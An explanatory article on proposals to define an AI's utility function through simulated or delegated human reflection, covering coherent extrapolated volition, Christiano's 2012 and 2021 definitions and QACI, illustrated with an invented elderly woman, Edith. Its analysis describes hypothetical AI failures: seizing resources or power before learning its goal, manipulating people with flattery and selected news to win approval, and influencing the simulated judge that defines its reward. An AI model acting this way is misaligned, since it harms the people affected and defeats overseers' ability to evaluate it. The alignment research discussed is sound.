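# Learning a utility function from simulated human judgements through iterated refinement

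## Why ask a simulated human what an AI should value

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Most approaches need some statement of the goal, but one group of proposals, with roots in 2004, avoids writing that statement by hand. The designers describe a person, ask that person a question about what is good, and let them reconsider it many times with access to their earlier answers. The final result becomes the AI's goal. No real person could answer enough questions for long enough, so the proposals use a simulated human, which is either an exact copy of a person or a model that a machine has learned from examples. The "iterated refinement" in the title is the repetition of this question-and-answer step, with each round using the results of earlier rounds.

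### Utility functions

In many of these proposals, the goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Outcomes are rarely certain, so the agent also needs probabilities. For each action, it multiplies the number for each outcome by the chance of that outcome and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

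An AI that knows only how a person ranks outcomes can still make the wrong choice for her, because a decision under risk also depends on how much better she considers one outcome than another. Edith, an invented woman of 82, lives alone and has already had one fall. If she stays in her own house, she has a 75 per cent chance of keeping on her feet and a 25 per cent chance of breaking a hip. If her utility function gives these outcomes a 10 and a 2, staying is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. If a place in a care home is worth a certain 7, she should stay. But if the broken hip scores −10 instead of 2, staying is worth only 7.5 − 2.5 = 5, and she should move. In both cases she ranks safe years at home first, the care home second and a broken hip last.

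Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), though it has well-known challengers. One of them holds that some goods can't be compared on a common scale. A longer life and a freer life might be two such goods, in which case Edith's numbers are already a distortion.

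### Why nobody can write one down

Edith's example needed three numbers. A machine with broad powers would need a number for every state of the world it might bring about, and small omissions could do serious harm. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the difficulty by noting that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Suppose a person's utility function is a sum of components, U1, U2, U3 and so on, and a programmer somehow copies the first ten into a machine. The machine will sacrifice the missing components, U11 to U245, whenever doing so slightly increases the first ten. It might, for example, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. A cruder target would fail sooner. An AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

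Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose essays supply much of the formalism for these proposals, reached a similar view in *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment. The essay argues that Christiano's preferences can probably be expressed as a utility function over possible worlds, but that this function is unlikely to have a simple specification, and that Christiano would not know a simple specification even if one existed.

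*Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reasonably replies that the famous failures come from a few people who spent a small part of their time on the problem. A thousand researchers working for a decade might do much better. How much better depends on whether value is "fragile", meaning that a nearly correct specification is almost useless, like a telephone number with one wrong digit. People disagree about whether it is. The reply works better against anecdotes about smiley faces than against Yudkowsky's counting argument, because a longer list helps only if somebody can tell when it is complete. Yudkowsky also concedes that human minds do not run on utility functions, so even a perfect list would be an approximation, and people's preferences may not be consistent enough for one correct list to exist.

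### First answers and considered judgement

A model trained to predict what people say when asked what an AI should value would reproduce any flaws in their answers, though it would remove the need to write the utility function by hand.

The simplest defect in a person's judgement is ignorance. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in another sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. A system that perfectly predicted Fred's words and acted on them would give him the empty box. Haste causes similar errors. Someone who wants a banana may settle on an elaborate system of ropes and sticks when another week of thought would have turned up a much simpler method. Some questions are also beyond a person's present understanding. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI,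 correcting a fact or two would not enable him to say how to program a benevolent one. He would need years of education, and might have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Slightly different educations would probably lead him to write different programs.

These cases call for Fred's considered judgement, which is what a person would conclude after enough time, information and help, rather than their first answer. The gap between the two is tiny in the case of the boxes, where Fred would agree to the correction at once, and enormous in the case of the AI program. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance" and treats it as a danger. He argues that a helpful friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in others' lives for their own good. Nobody should believe a politician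 who claims to know what Fred really wants while Fred protests. For machines, Yudkowsky proposed that remote, improved versions of ourselves should find it easy to veto a plan and hard to command one that we cannot understand.

More thinking may also fail to help. Christiano raises this objection in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, using the example of a four-year-old whose views on political economy would probably be no better after unlimited reflection than the child's knee-jerk reaction. Reflection might likewise fail adults on questions that are as far above them as economics is above four-year-olds. Christiano replies that adults may have crossed a threshold, because they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and can use the answer if given a few days. Christiano's supporting example is chess, where an adult who could look up the right verdict on every later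 position would probably play perfectly, while the child would still play terribly. But chess has rules that determine who has won, and for questions about what is good the threshold is a conjecture. Christiano presents it as one, and adds that considered judgement would at least be much wiser than what people have now.

### Where the idea comes from

Indirect normativity means specifying an AI's goal by a process that would find the right values, without listing them. The term is Bostrom's, and *Superintelligence* contrasts it with direct specification, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Yudkowsky had proposed such a process in 2004, before the term existed. Under this proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.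 It would act only where the resulting wishes agree, judged by their strength and clarity as well as by numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky meant the process as a starting point. It would first work out what process people would prefer to it, and would shut down if they wanted no such system. Yudkowsky did not specify how a computer should do the extrapolating, calling that part "something complicated". In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) still listed the scheme as a candidate for the best solution, but warned that it might be very difficult to implement. Christiano (2012) had already tried to make such a process precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Christiano believed this was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously end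 terribly, but did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### A common template

Precision of that kind means filling in some blanks, and the same five recur in every scheme that followed:

- a simulated answerer, which settles whose judgement counts and how the model of that person came about;
- a question;
- whatever each round passes to the next, which might be a bare answer, a page of notes or a whole trained model;
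- a stopping rule, such as a number of rounds, a time limit, or an answer that no longer changes;
- an output that an AI then acts on.

The last blank can be filled in more than one way. *Deliberation as a method to find the actual preferences of humans*, a comparison of such schemes, separates those that produce an explicit statement of values from those whose result shows only in what the AI does. An explicit output could also score the AI's possible actions instead of whole possible worlds, as Christiano's Arbital essay on decision theory suggests. Worlds are so vast that a person might have to become someone very different to judge them, while actions are more familiar.

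As a test case, a model of Edith, the simulated human, is asked how many years of life Edith would give up to stay in her own house. Her doctors expect her to live about six more years in a care home or about four at home, so staying would shorten her life by about two years. The process runs for three rounds, with a page of notes carried from each round to the next.

In the first round, the simulated Edith answers "none" within a minute, reasoning that being alive comes first. Her notes record the answer and two things she would like to check: what a day in the care home is like and how she felt during her last long stay in hospital.

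The second round begins with those notes. She reads the home's timetable, in which someone else decides when she eats and goes out. She rereads her hospital diary and finds that she was counting the days. Her answer is now up to three years. She also writes that she is worried she might answer differently if her memory were failing.

In the third round, the question covers that worry, and the answer depends on her condition. She would give up three years to stay in the house as long as she can manage her own day, but none once she no longer recognises it as hers.

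An AI acting on the first answer would book the care home, since staying at home would mean losing two years and she would give up none. An AI acting on the third would keep her at home and reserve a place in case her memory fails. The change depended largely on the notes, because if the first round had passed on only the word "none", the second would have had nothing to build on. Stopping after three rounds was also arbitrary, and a fourth in which she thought about her daughter's worry might have moved the answer back. A commenter on *Deliberation as a method to find the actual preferences of humans* doubts that such a process goes well by default, and thinks a person who deliberates alone is "highly likely to get stuck or go off the rails".

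### Defining a goal and training a model

The template has two different uses. In one, the goal is defined as the result the process would produce, and nobody runs the process. Similarly, "the last digit of 7 multiplied by itself a million times" names a particular digit, and we can work out that it is 1 without writing out the full number, which has more than 800,000 digits. Christiano's 2012 proposal was of this type. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his short summary of it, defines the goal as whatever values a simulated human would eventually decide on if placed in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources. In the discussion below the summary, one participant stressed that the AI has to reason about what the simulation would probably produce, but does not have to run it.

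An AI in that position is uncertain about its own goal and can treat this like any other uncertainty. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the considered score for Edith staying at home is 8, and a 20 per cent chance that it is 5. The expected score is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4, which is above the care home's 7, so the AI helps her stay and keeps looking for evidence.

This depends on the AI being able to learn something about the answer. Christiano hoped that if people can see that the process would condemn torture, an AI as capable as people could see it too. A critic in the same discussion constructed a case where that fails, by replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The definition still picks out the same person, and people can still say that torture would score badly, but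 an AI that works from the definition alone has no way to find out. The reply was that the AI could borrow the understanding humans have of one another, or just ask them. That seems right, but the proposal then depends on the AI's ability to connect a piece of mathematics with the people around it. Another participant worried that an AI might instead seize enormous resources to compute the answer exactly.

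In the other use, the process really runs, at least in part, and its answers become training data. Christiano's Arbital essay on considered judgement gives a recipe. It assumes a very good predictor, a program that reads a log of past questions and answers and forecasts the next entry. Call the predictor's answers J. For 99 per cent of questions, the predictor answers alone by forecasting what the person would have written. In the other 1 per cent of cases it still answers, and the following also happens:

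1. The system draws a training question.
2. The real person spends a few days answering it, and may put any number of further questions to the predictor along the way.
3. The system adds the question and the person's answer to the log.

R[J] denotes the answers the person gives with J's help. Each pass through the steps trains the predictor to forecast R[J], so the person's assisted answers become the standard for the unassisted ones. If the forecasts were perfect, J would equal R[J], and further reflection of the same kind would change nothing. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

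Real predictors make mistakes, and the first version of the recipe barely penalises the ones that matter most. It draws training questions at random, and nearly all random strings of text are gibberish, so a predictor could handle 99.999 per cent of them correctly and still get every meaningful question wrong. To fix this, Christiano has the predictor also forecast which questions people will ask it, and draws the training questions from that forecast.

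Errors therefore have different effects in the two uses. When the process defines the goal, an AI that misjudges Edith's considered answer is wrong by its own standard and has a reason to correct the mistake. A model trained on data from the process has the misjudgement built in, and may have no other standard to check it against. However, people can test a trained model by giving the real Edith a few days with the same question and comparing her answer with the forecast, which nobody can do for a simulation that never runs.

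## One person with unlimited time, and a chain of future selves

Paul Christiano has twice defined an AI's goal in terms of what a person would eventually judge. In the 2012 version, a mathematical model of one person gets an unlimited computer and unlimited time, and its final output measures how well the AI has done. The 2021 version drops this imaginary setting and follows a person through a chain of later selves, each saying who they would trust with the next decision. Much of the second design addresses faults that readers found in the first.

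### The 2012 definition

The definition has three parts, called H, T and U.

H is a model of one particular human brain, defined as whichever model explains a large amount of neuroimaging data recorded from that brain. Nobody could carry out the brute-force search needed to find H, but the definition only has to specify the search. A reply in *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a forum debate about the scheme, describes a simpler variant. A person produces a long string of data, and the AI looks for the program most likely to have generated it, under a rule that roughly halves a program's starting probability for every extra bit of length. A program ten bits shorter than another starts out about 1,000 times as likely. The selected program should behave much like a copy of the person, but it may also include more than the person, since the room and the keyboard affected the data too.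 The reply's author lists this among the open problems but expects "clever tricks" to deal with it.

T is the computer that H works with. It has no limits on speed or memory, but Christiano said that it could be specified by the mathematical definition of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, or by a formal description of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. H submits programs and T returns their output. If a program never finished, H would wait forever and the goal would have no value. T could cut off any program that runs for more than, say, a million years, but H will eventually need calculations of any length, so Christiano saw no safeguard that covers every case. One reader proposed an extra instruction that would let H check in advance whether a program will ever finish. No real computer can do this for all programs, but a definition can assume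 it, although this would make T harder for the AI to reason about.

The AI tries to maximise U, the number that H outputs at the end. The 2012 definition of U is unusual for a utility function because it doesn't take a world as input. Christiano's essay on Arbital keeps the usual form and defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge that world to be after idealised reflection. Under the 2012 definition, the AI can affect U only because H, with T's help, can simulate the world outside, find the AI in it and see what the AI does.

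Suppose H is a model of Edith. H simulates the AI, then outputs 0.8 if the simulated AI helps her stay at home and 0.7 if it moves her to the care home. The AI cannot change this calculation directly, but if it decides to keep her at home, the copy in H's simulation does the same, because both run the same program, and H outputs 0.8. An agent that reasons like this treats its choice as determining what every copy of its program does. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an attempt to make this idea precise.

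Outputting only a number leaves nearly everything to H, so the designers need not decide beforehand whether values attach to worlds, histories or actions. Christiano also hoped that H could use the number to steer the AI in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a quite different kind of agent. A participant in the 2012 discussion doubted that a single real number could express everything that matters, and thought that no self-contained calculation could replace observing the world. The second objection is harder to answer, because H would have to identify the actual Edith and the actual AI among all the worlds T can simulate.

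Since the AI never has to finish calculating U, it can work with estimates. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay prompted by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody can count them, but mathematicians know that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below that limit is prime. Christiano thought it infeasible to predict exactly what very long deliberation would conclude. He wanted a system that picks the action with the highest expected U, given its uncertainty about H.

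### Whether the definition tells the AI anything

An exact definition can still be useless to the agent that has it. The critic who proposed replacing Edith's brain recordings with a cryptographic hash was making this point. The AI would receive a hash of, say, 256 bits, and the definition would begin with a search through every possible data set until one produces this hash. If the hash is long enough, only the right recordings will match, so H and U are unchanged.

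The AI, however, has only a formula containing 256 arbitrary-looking bits. Those bits could stand for a kind person's brain or a sadist's, so as far as the AI can tell from the formula, torture and kindness have the same expected score. The critic used this hypothetical hash to challenge Christiano's assumption that an AI as capable as people could carry out any reasoning about U that people can.

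Christiano's proposal already had a fallback for an AI that could not do this reasoning. The AI could borrow people's methods of predicting one another, or just ask them. The critic quoted this fallback and rejected it too. To borrow people's methods, the AI would first need a usable model of a person, which seemed implausible with the computing power it might start with. Asking would not help either, because people could not explain "torture" to the AI in formal terms.

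Both objections to the fallback are much weaker now than they were in 2012. Language models learn a lot about people from ordinary text before anyone gives them a goal, and they can discuss torture without a formal definition of it. The AI would still have to connect that knowledge with the formula by concluding that a particular string of bits is in its goal because somebody on Earth scanned a human brain, and that H therefore resembles the people it has read about.

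Christiano had doubts about this inference. An AI that favours simple explanations of what it observes might conclude that it is in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives. It would then draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Christiano expected a properly formulated UDT to avoid this problem, but said that the question needed some thought. Nine years later, when the critic asked why he had changed the definition, his first reason was that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract goal.

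### Influence on the person inside the definition

Simulating the AI also gives the AI a way to influence H. If H works out what the AI would do, the AI can choose its behaviour to affect what H concludes. One participant feared that the AI would lead H to settle on a goal that is easy to satisfy, and on reflection called this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that H should do its early thinking without outside input or simulations of the AI, because the AI cannot influence H if H does not observe it. Christiano added that H would simulate the AI once H was powerful enough, since that is how H controls it.

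An exam has a similar structure. A pupil should be able to raise her mark by answering better, but not by influencing the marking scheme. H has to settle the scheme before looking at the pupil, and has to judge when it is safe to look.

Agents other than the AI might also try to influence H. A forum post titled *an argument against indirect normativity* announced a new objection, which the poster said Christiano agreed was serious. The poster withheld the details because they depended on a topic the forum had banned, but several replies discuss blackmail. With unlimited computing power, H could work out what distant or merely possible agents would do, and an agent that expects to appear in H's calculations could commit to a threat. If H gave in, both H's output and the AI would serve the blackmailer.

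One commenter replied that Christiano's scheme is not especially vulnerable to blackmail, because any AI that meets agents capable of credible commitments faces the same danger until somebody works out how to make blackmail unprofitable. Another thought that H could notice any problem people notice now, and refuse to bargain until ready. That works only if H notices the problem before thinking about the blackmailer in enough detail to receive the threat.

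H could also go wrong without an adversary. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which Christiano's proposal inspired, describes a search through all possible future worlds for one that meets a set of criteria for a good outcome. Unless the criteria are perfect, some worlds will meet them all and still be horrible, and people who took the time to inspect such a world would get "sucked in" by it. An unconstrained search will find these worlds even if nobody designed them. H could choose to search more cautiously, but the definition does nothing to ensure this.

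### Acting before the goal is known

Even if H's thinking goes well, the AI has to act on the day it is switched on. In the earlier case, the AI gives Edith's stay at home an 80 per cent chance of scoring 8 and a 20 per cent chance of scoring 5, against a certain 7 for the care home. If it acts now, it keeps her at home, for an expected score of 7.4. If it first learned which score was right, it would keep her at home if the score was 8 and move her if it was 5, for an expected score of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8. Learning the right score first would therefore raise the expected score by 0.4.

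Now suppose the AI can get the answer only by diverting the electricity from her street to a computer. It will do so if it expects H to count the power cut as a loss of less than 0.4. An AI that has already learned how people feel about power cuts will leave the power on, but one that hasn't yet learned anything about people has no reason to expect H to count the power cut as a loss at all.

Participants in the 2012 discussion worried about the same thing on a larger scale. An AI that starts without any understanding of human values has no moral guidance until it has H's answer. It might begin by consuming the world for resources, and if U were too complicated, it might never get past that phase. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition could have the same flaw, since it also leaves an AI unsure of its goal for a long time. One participant was less alarmed, and thought that an AI able to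 realize it should take over the world could also realize it should avoid destroying the world in the process. This participant worried more that an AI with realistic computing power would do nothing at all.

The optimistic view requires the AI to have some crude knowledge of H from the start. Christiano had aimed for a goal that would not obviously end terribly even if an AI pursued it "without any caveats or restrictions", so he could not rely on telling the AI to wait. Whether the AI gets this knowledge early enough depends on the same inference that the hash argument is directed against.

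### What isolation might do to H

An informal example in the proposal gave a person 100 years to think. One reader compared this to being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of your life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years you might be mentally ill, or resentful enough to give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulation of you would feel the same. Entertainment might distract you from the question or alter your values. If the simulation ended as soon as you answered, you might think mostly about your own end.

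Christiano replied that the box contains an unlimited computer. Among the first things H would create are very pleasant surroundings and company, which could be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Readers also objected to this plan. A moral person might refuse to simulate whole worlds by brute force, because some of them would be full of suffering. Someone with total control over their surroundings could put off the question indefinitely in favour of an attractive companion. One commenter thought it far too hard for one person to build and organise a society while keeping their own values from drifting, as H would have to. A later scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), requires much shorter stretches of work.

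Christiano himself raised a different worry, that the definition could change the values it was meant to find. H would soon realise that they must be in a hypothetical situation, because ordinary life doesn't include an infinitely powerful computer. Christiano expected that his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he were in H's place.

Somebody also has to choose what the model includes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes people care about others, which is a reason to keep it in. The essay also asks whose brain the designers should model, at what point in that person's life, in what environment and for how long, and argues that each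 of these technical-looking choices is a choice about values. A model of Edith fitted before her fall might well give a different answer about the care home than one fitted after it. The essay allows that there may be a best answer so conspicuous that nearly every starting point leads to it, but its author would not bet the future on that.

The opening post of *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects to the whole strategy, arguing that Christiano leaves out every detail of how to extrapolate values by handing the problem to simulated people. It proposes that researchers do the work directly, by explaining how humans make decisions, idealising that process by its own standards, and building the result into an AI. The reply was that nobody had a promising way to start on the direct problem, whereas the indirect one at least looked tractable. The second step of the proposal is also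 less direct than it sounds, because someone has to find out what a person's own standards imply, which is the work Christiano wanted H to do.

Self-interest causes a problem that no improvement in H's surroundings would solve. Suppose H concludes, after long reflection, that a large part of what a person rightly values is their own welfare. H's "my own welfare" refers to H, so the AI would look after the simulation of Edith and give the real Edith no special priority. The critic who raised this problem thought that other forms of indirect normativity shared it. In the same discussion, the proposal was also described as a trade in which the AI makes our world good and H gives the AI a high number in return. People on Earth benefit from this trade only as long as H cares about them.

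### The 2021 definition

The later definition comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It is mainly about how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows. In the running example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It may know that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, while the people watching still see the diamond on their screen. The report concentrates on questions that people understand and that have unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. How good the distant future will be is not such a question. To judge whether an alien form of life matters morally, for example, people might need concepts they do not have yet.

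An appendix sketches how honest answers to simple questions could guide a powerful AI all the same. The person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, and leaves larger questions to somebody better placed to answer them:

1. The AI considers many possible worlds, each the result of different actions. Most of them contain people to whom today's person could delegate, such as later versions of the same person.
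2. Today's person asks the AI about these candidates and picks the one whose decisions they would most trust. This is H1.
3. The AI predicts whom H1 would pick from the same set of worlds. This is H2.
4. The process continues for a long time, and the AI then takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like most.

If u_t(p) is how strongly the delegate H_t would like to hand over to person p, then H_(t+1) is the p with the highest u_t(p). The default choice is oneself in the near future, because people tend to trust similar versions of themselves. Someone who is about to die, or who thinks another person is wiser, can choose differently. In the report's example, the candidates are "me from tomorrow" if the AI locks the door and "me from tomorrow" if it does not. If one missed a meal and the other ate, that is a reason to choose the one who ate. The person choosing does not try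 to calculate the long-run consequences.

### A three-step chain

Suppose a room in the care home becomes free on Monday and the offer expires that night. Edith's AI can accept the room, decline it, or pay a small deposit to hold it for a month.

Edith cannot say on Monday which choice would give her the best life, but she can compare how Tuesday would go under each. If the AI accepts the room, the removal men come early and she misses lunch. If it lets the room go, she eats well but lies awake regretting it. If it pays the deposit, she eats and sleeps. She would rather leave the next decision to the Edith who exists on Tuesday after the deposit is paid, so that Edith becomes H1.

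The AI then predicts whom H1 would choose. On one possible Wednesday, Edith spends the afternoon with a salesman from the home. On another, she visits the home with her daughter, has a meal there and reads the timetable. H1 would rather trust the Edith who visited, so this Edith becomes H2.

H2 has noticed that someone else decides when the residents eat. She is also tired that evening, and would rather leave the decision to H3, a Thursday Edith who has slept and has talked to her doctor about her memory. If the chain stops here, the AI predicts what H3 would think of Monday's three options. H3 wants to stay in her house for as long as she can manage her own day, but would like to have the room in reserve, so the AI pays the deposit.

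It does all this on Monday, before any of the three later Ediths exists. It doesn't need to predict H3's views on care homes in much detail, because almost any Thursday Edith would be glad to still have both options.

The example leaves out chance. In reality Monday's Edith would choose a probability distribution over delegates, and the next step would have to combine all the delegates' views. Suppose half of the possible Tuesday Ediths slept well and half did not. The rested ones give a visit to the home 9 points and a quiet day 6, while the tired ones give the visit 3 and the quiet day 7. The visit averages 6 and the quiet day 6.5, so the chain continues through the quiet day. But averaging is only right if a point from a rested Edith is worth the same as a point from a tired one. The authors acknowledge that combining the scores raises questions that are not straightforward, and believe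 they have answers.

A delegate might also find herself in a bad situation, for example because the AI has no way to get her food that night, and wish that it had acted differently. The AI needs to learn from such complaints what to do now to keep her safe later.

### How much the AI has to know

The delegates have an easier life than H did, because they live in the physical world with ordinary company and an AI that defends them. Christiano wanted them to be indistinguishable from the real people of the future, so that none of them would think, "I must be one of the hypothetical humans who define the utility function." The AI also no longer has to connect an abstract formula with a brain. Instead, it predicts people and physical events. Anyone who still believes in long simulated reflection can delegate to a simulation.

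The risk that the AI will do damage before it learns its goal is smaller if two of the report's assumptions hold. The first is that keeping people safe and relatively happy is fairly easy, even for an AI pursuing complex plans. The second is that people can accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to figure out what is good, and in the meantime does the basics by present moral standards. The AI then needs to understand very little about what people will eventually want. It keeps them safe, acquires influence that they can use for many purposes, and uses it as they direct once they have decided.

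A comparison with a hostile AI supports the claim that this is feasible. An AI that seeks power for itself has to work out which actions bring lasting influence, and has to plan for future copies of itself that will gather resources for still later copies. An aligned AI of equal ability can use the same reasoning on people's behalf, as long as it also understands what "safe" means to them. If no AI can plan that far ahead, the aligned one does not need to. However, the comparison leaves out the resources that the aligned AI uses to protect people. A rival that does not care about people can put those resources to other uses, so the plan could fail if protection required a lot of them.

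The delegates can take their time, which ARC treats as the purpose of the arrangement. A reply on ARC's behalf in *how is arc planning to use elk* describes the aim as giving people the time, space and safety to find out what they want. AI may help if people choose, but it should not replace their deliberation just because competition forces them to deploy it. So the complaint about outsourcing is weaker against the 2021 version. Small errors could still build up from one delegate to the next. The report answers that people already run this risk, because what they do today affects who will make their decisions tomorrow.

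### Judging a future from outside it

An AI might judge a plan by asking the people who live with its results. They know their own circumstances best, but the AI could then get a high score by changing the people instead of their circumstances. Suppose plan A gives Edith a secure income. She rates it 7 by her present standards, and still rates it 7 after living with it. Plan B gives her very little, and she rates it 3 by her present standards, but it includes months of flattery and carefully selected news, after which she rates it 10. An AI that relies on her later ratings will choose plan B.

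The report's remedy, called decoupled evaluation, is to have each world judged by a human who doesn't live in it. Someone outside both futures asks the AI what it predicts, then scores plan A at 7 and plan B at 3. The Edith in plan B may be delighted, but her delight no longer determines the score, so the AI gains nothing by producing it. The report describes this as a special case of an idea it credits to Everitt's 2018 work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

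When someone judges a plan before anyone carries it out, the plan's effects cannot yet have influenced the judgement. Hindsight gives the judge more information, but by then the plan may have changed the judge's mind. An AI that learned only from approval given in hindsight would therefore have a reason to bring about futures in which people have come to approve.

A judgement that looks like foresight can turn into hindsight if the judge has to rely on how people in the future feel. When a future has strange technology and new ideologies, today's judge may have little to go on except that its people seem happy, and they would also seem happy if they had been successfully manipulated. Written reports from the future have the same weakness if the AI has influenced their writers. Decoupling protects the score, but the judge still needs information about the future. The scheme gets this from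 honest answers to basic questions, such as whether people are living normal lives, eating normal food and breathing normal air.

This is one reason to look only a short way ahead. Christiano doesn't expect someone today to tell whether a person in 2030 is doing well. The person in 2029 can make that judgement, once a person in 2028 has confirmed that 2029 is going well. He thinks of the judgement as a "whitelist" of influences that people want. He concedes that such a list could be hard to draw up. People's views develop through social life, which involves competition, and it may be difficult to separate welcome influences from manipulation with the help of AI advisers.

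### Manipulation that nobody can detect

Even a careful daily check would miss some manipulation. The report describes a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. Nothing would look wrong on any single day, or to someone who later examined all of the viewer's thinking over those years.

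The paper tentatively proposes comparing many versions of the viewer. Before watching, the viewer does not much care which of many advertisements comes on. Suppose there are 100 advertisements, and 99 of the resulting viewers would score a future devoted to paperclips at −10 while one would score it at +10. The AI should use the average, −9.8, rather than the score of the one viewer who happens to exist. No one has to discover how the advertisement worked, or even that it was manipulative. The method relies on successful manipulation being rare unless somebody has selected for it.

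The conditions in which people think well may also be rare. Suppose that humans stay sane only in the mixture of gases they are used to, and that slightly different air slowly drives them mad without obvious symptoms. If an AI averaged over many possible atmospheres, most versions of a person would go mad, and the AI would take their conclusions as correct. To prevent this, the proposal lets other arguments override the average, in particular the argument that some conditions are closest to those in which humans have lived. It does not give the same weight to whatever would happen by default, since the default may include the paperclip marketer.

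The comparison works only if the AI can also describe what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently. That is much harder than predicting the effects of its own actions, and the authors say it might remain an open problem even if AIs answered every ordinary question honestly. They present the whole approach as their current best guess.

### Improbable futures and silent delegates

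The critic who had asked Christiano about the change of definition also saw two problems with the new one. The first is that each delegate picks a favourite from among the possible worlds, so after many steps the chain may reach a person in a world that the AI thinks very unlikely. A hostile AI that seeks power only has to predict the likely futures, so it might know little about such a person. In that case, the reasoning that the two AIs share would not be enough.

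Christiano answered that he wants delegates who are very similar to the people who will actually exist. Very alien humans scare him because they are hard to predict and may behave strangely. His answer deals with the problem if people stick to familiar delegates. But the procedure as the report describes it lets each person pick a favourite, and he did not say what would stop a delegate from preferring someone unusual.

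The second problem is how to get the last delegate's opinion about Monday's decision. She is busy with her own life, perhaps many years later. The AI could copy her into a virtual room, explain the situation and ask, but the copy would know she was not in the real world, which Christiano had wanted to avoid.

His answer was that nobody needs to ask her about Monday. Each delegate only says what she wants from her own future, as people normally do when instructing an AI. If the AI cannot get her what she wants as well as it could have in some other world, it goes back and considers a different first move. She does not know that this is about to happen, and never has to judge her world as a whole.

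But a wiser delegate might work it out. Suppose that at 85 Edith learns that her AI kept her at home by quietly taking the only night nurse in town away from a sicker neighbour. She thinks this was wrong. If she says so, the AI will choose differently on Monday, and the Edith who has lived those three years will never exist. So she says she is happy with everything, and the AI has no reason to leave the nurse with the neighbour.

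Christiano said it was not clear how to handle this. He thinks any approach would have trouble if delegates regret something about their own early deliberation. The problem is more specific to this approach if they dislike what the AI did and keep quiet to protect themselves. Critics raised a similar objection about selfish values in 2012, when they feared that H would direct the AI's help towards H. The delegates are real people or close to it, but they too have something to lose by answering honestly.

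The harm could go beyond individual lies. If people look for signs that a possible future is their own, and prefer it for that reason, the AI can no longer learn from their complaints about its actions. It would then lose its incentive to acquire the resources they will need later. Christiano saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up decoupled evaluation, which protects against manipulation. He thought many other ways of defining values had the problem more severely, since judges in any decoupled scheme might favour their own world. He also thought the approaches that seemed to avoid the problem did so only by being vague about what "values" means.

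## A chain of counterfactual question-and-answer sessions

In Christiano's 2012 definition, the simulated person had to think for an unlimited time in surroundings unlike any real life. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, proposed getting a similar amount of thought from many short stretches of ordinary life. Leake's scheme defines an AI's goal by what a real person would have written on one particular day if a file on their computer had contained different text. The person's answer can lead to another session in which they read their own notes, so the thinking can continue for as long as they need.

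Leake calls the scheme the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). The interval is the time between a question and its answer, and it is counterfactual because nobody actually asks the question. Researchers at Orthogonal, a small European non-profit that Leake co-founded, pronounce the abbreviation "quashy".

### One real session

Suppose Edith is the user. The real events take a single day:

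1. A program on her computer collects random data from her webcam and other sources, and saves about a gigabyte of it. Leake calls this file the question.
2. Edith opens the file and finds gibberish. At the end of the day she saves a second file, the answer.
3. Only then does the AI start. Its goal is the utility function that the answer file would have contained if the question file had read "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough blank spaces to fill the gigabyte.

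Edith has to understand the scheme beforehand so that she would know what to do if she opened the file and found a readable sentence. In reality she doesn't find one, and the AI has to work out what she would have written if she had. It could simulate her in detail or make rough guesses, and a well-designed AI would put in as much effort as the decision warranted.

The session ends before the AI exists, so the AI has no ordinary way to influence Edith's answer, whereas it might flatter a later Edith or select the news she sees. But this also seems to freeze her values as they stood on one day. Leake addresses this worry in a dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*. One character argues that a sensible user, rather than writing down her passing tastes, would ask for a world in which people can keep reconsidering what they want, and would freeze only her view of how they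 should do so.

### Three sessions

Nobody can write a good utility function in a day, so Edith's answer file may contain any mathematical expression that evaluates to a utility function, including one that refers to another session. In such an expression, QACI("some text") stands for what she would have written if the question file had contained that text.

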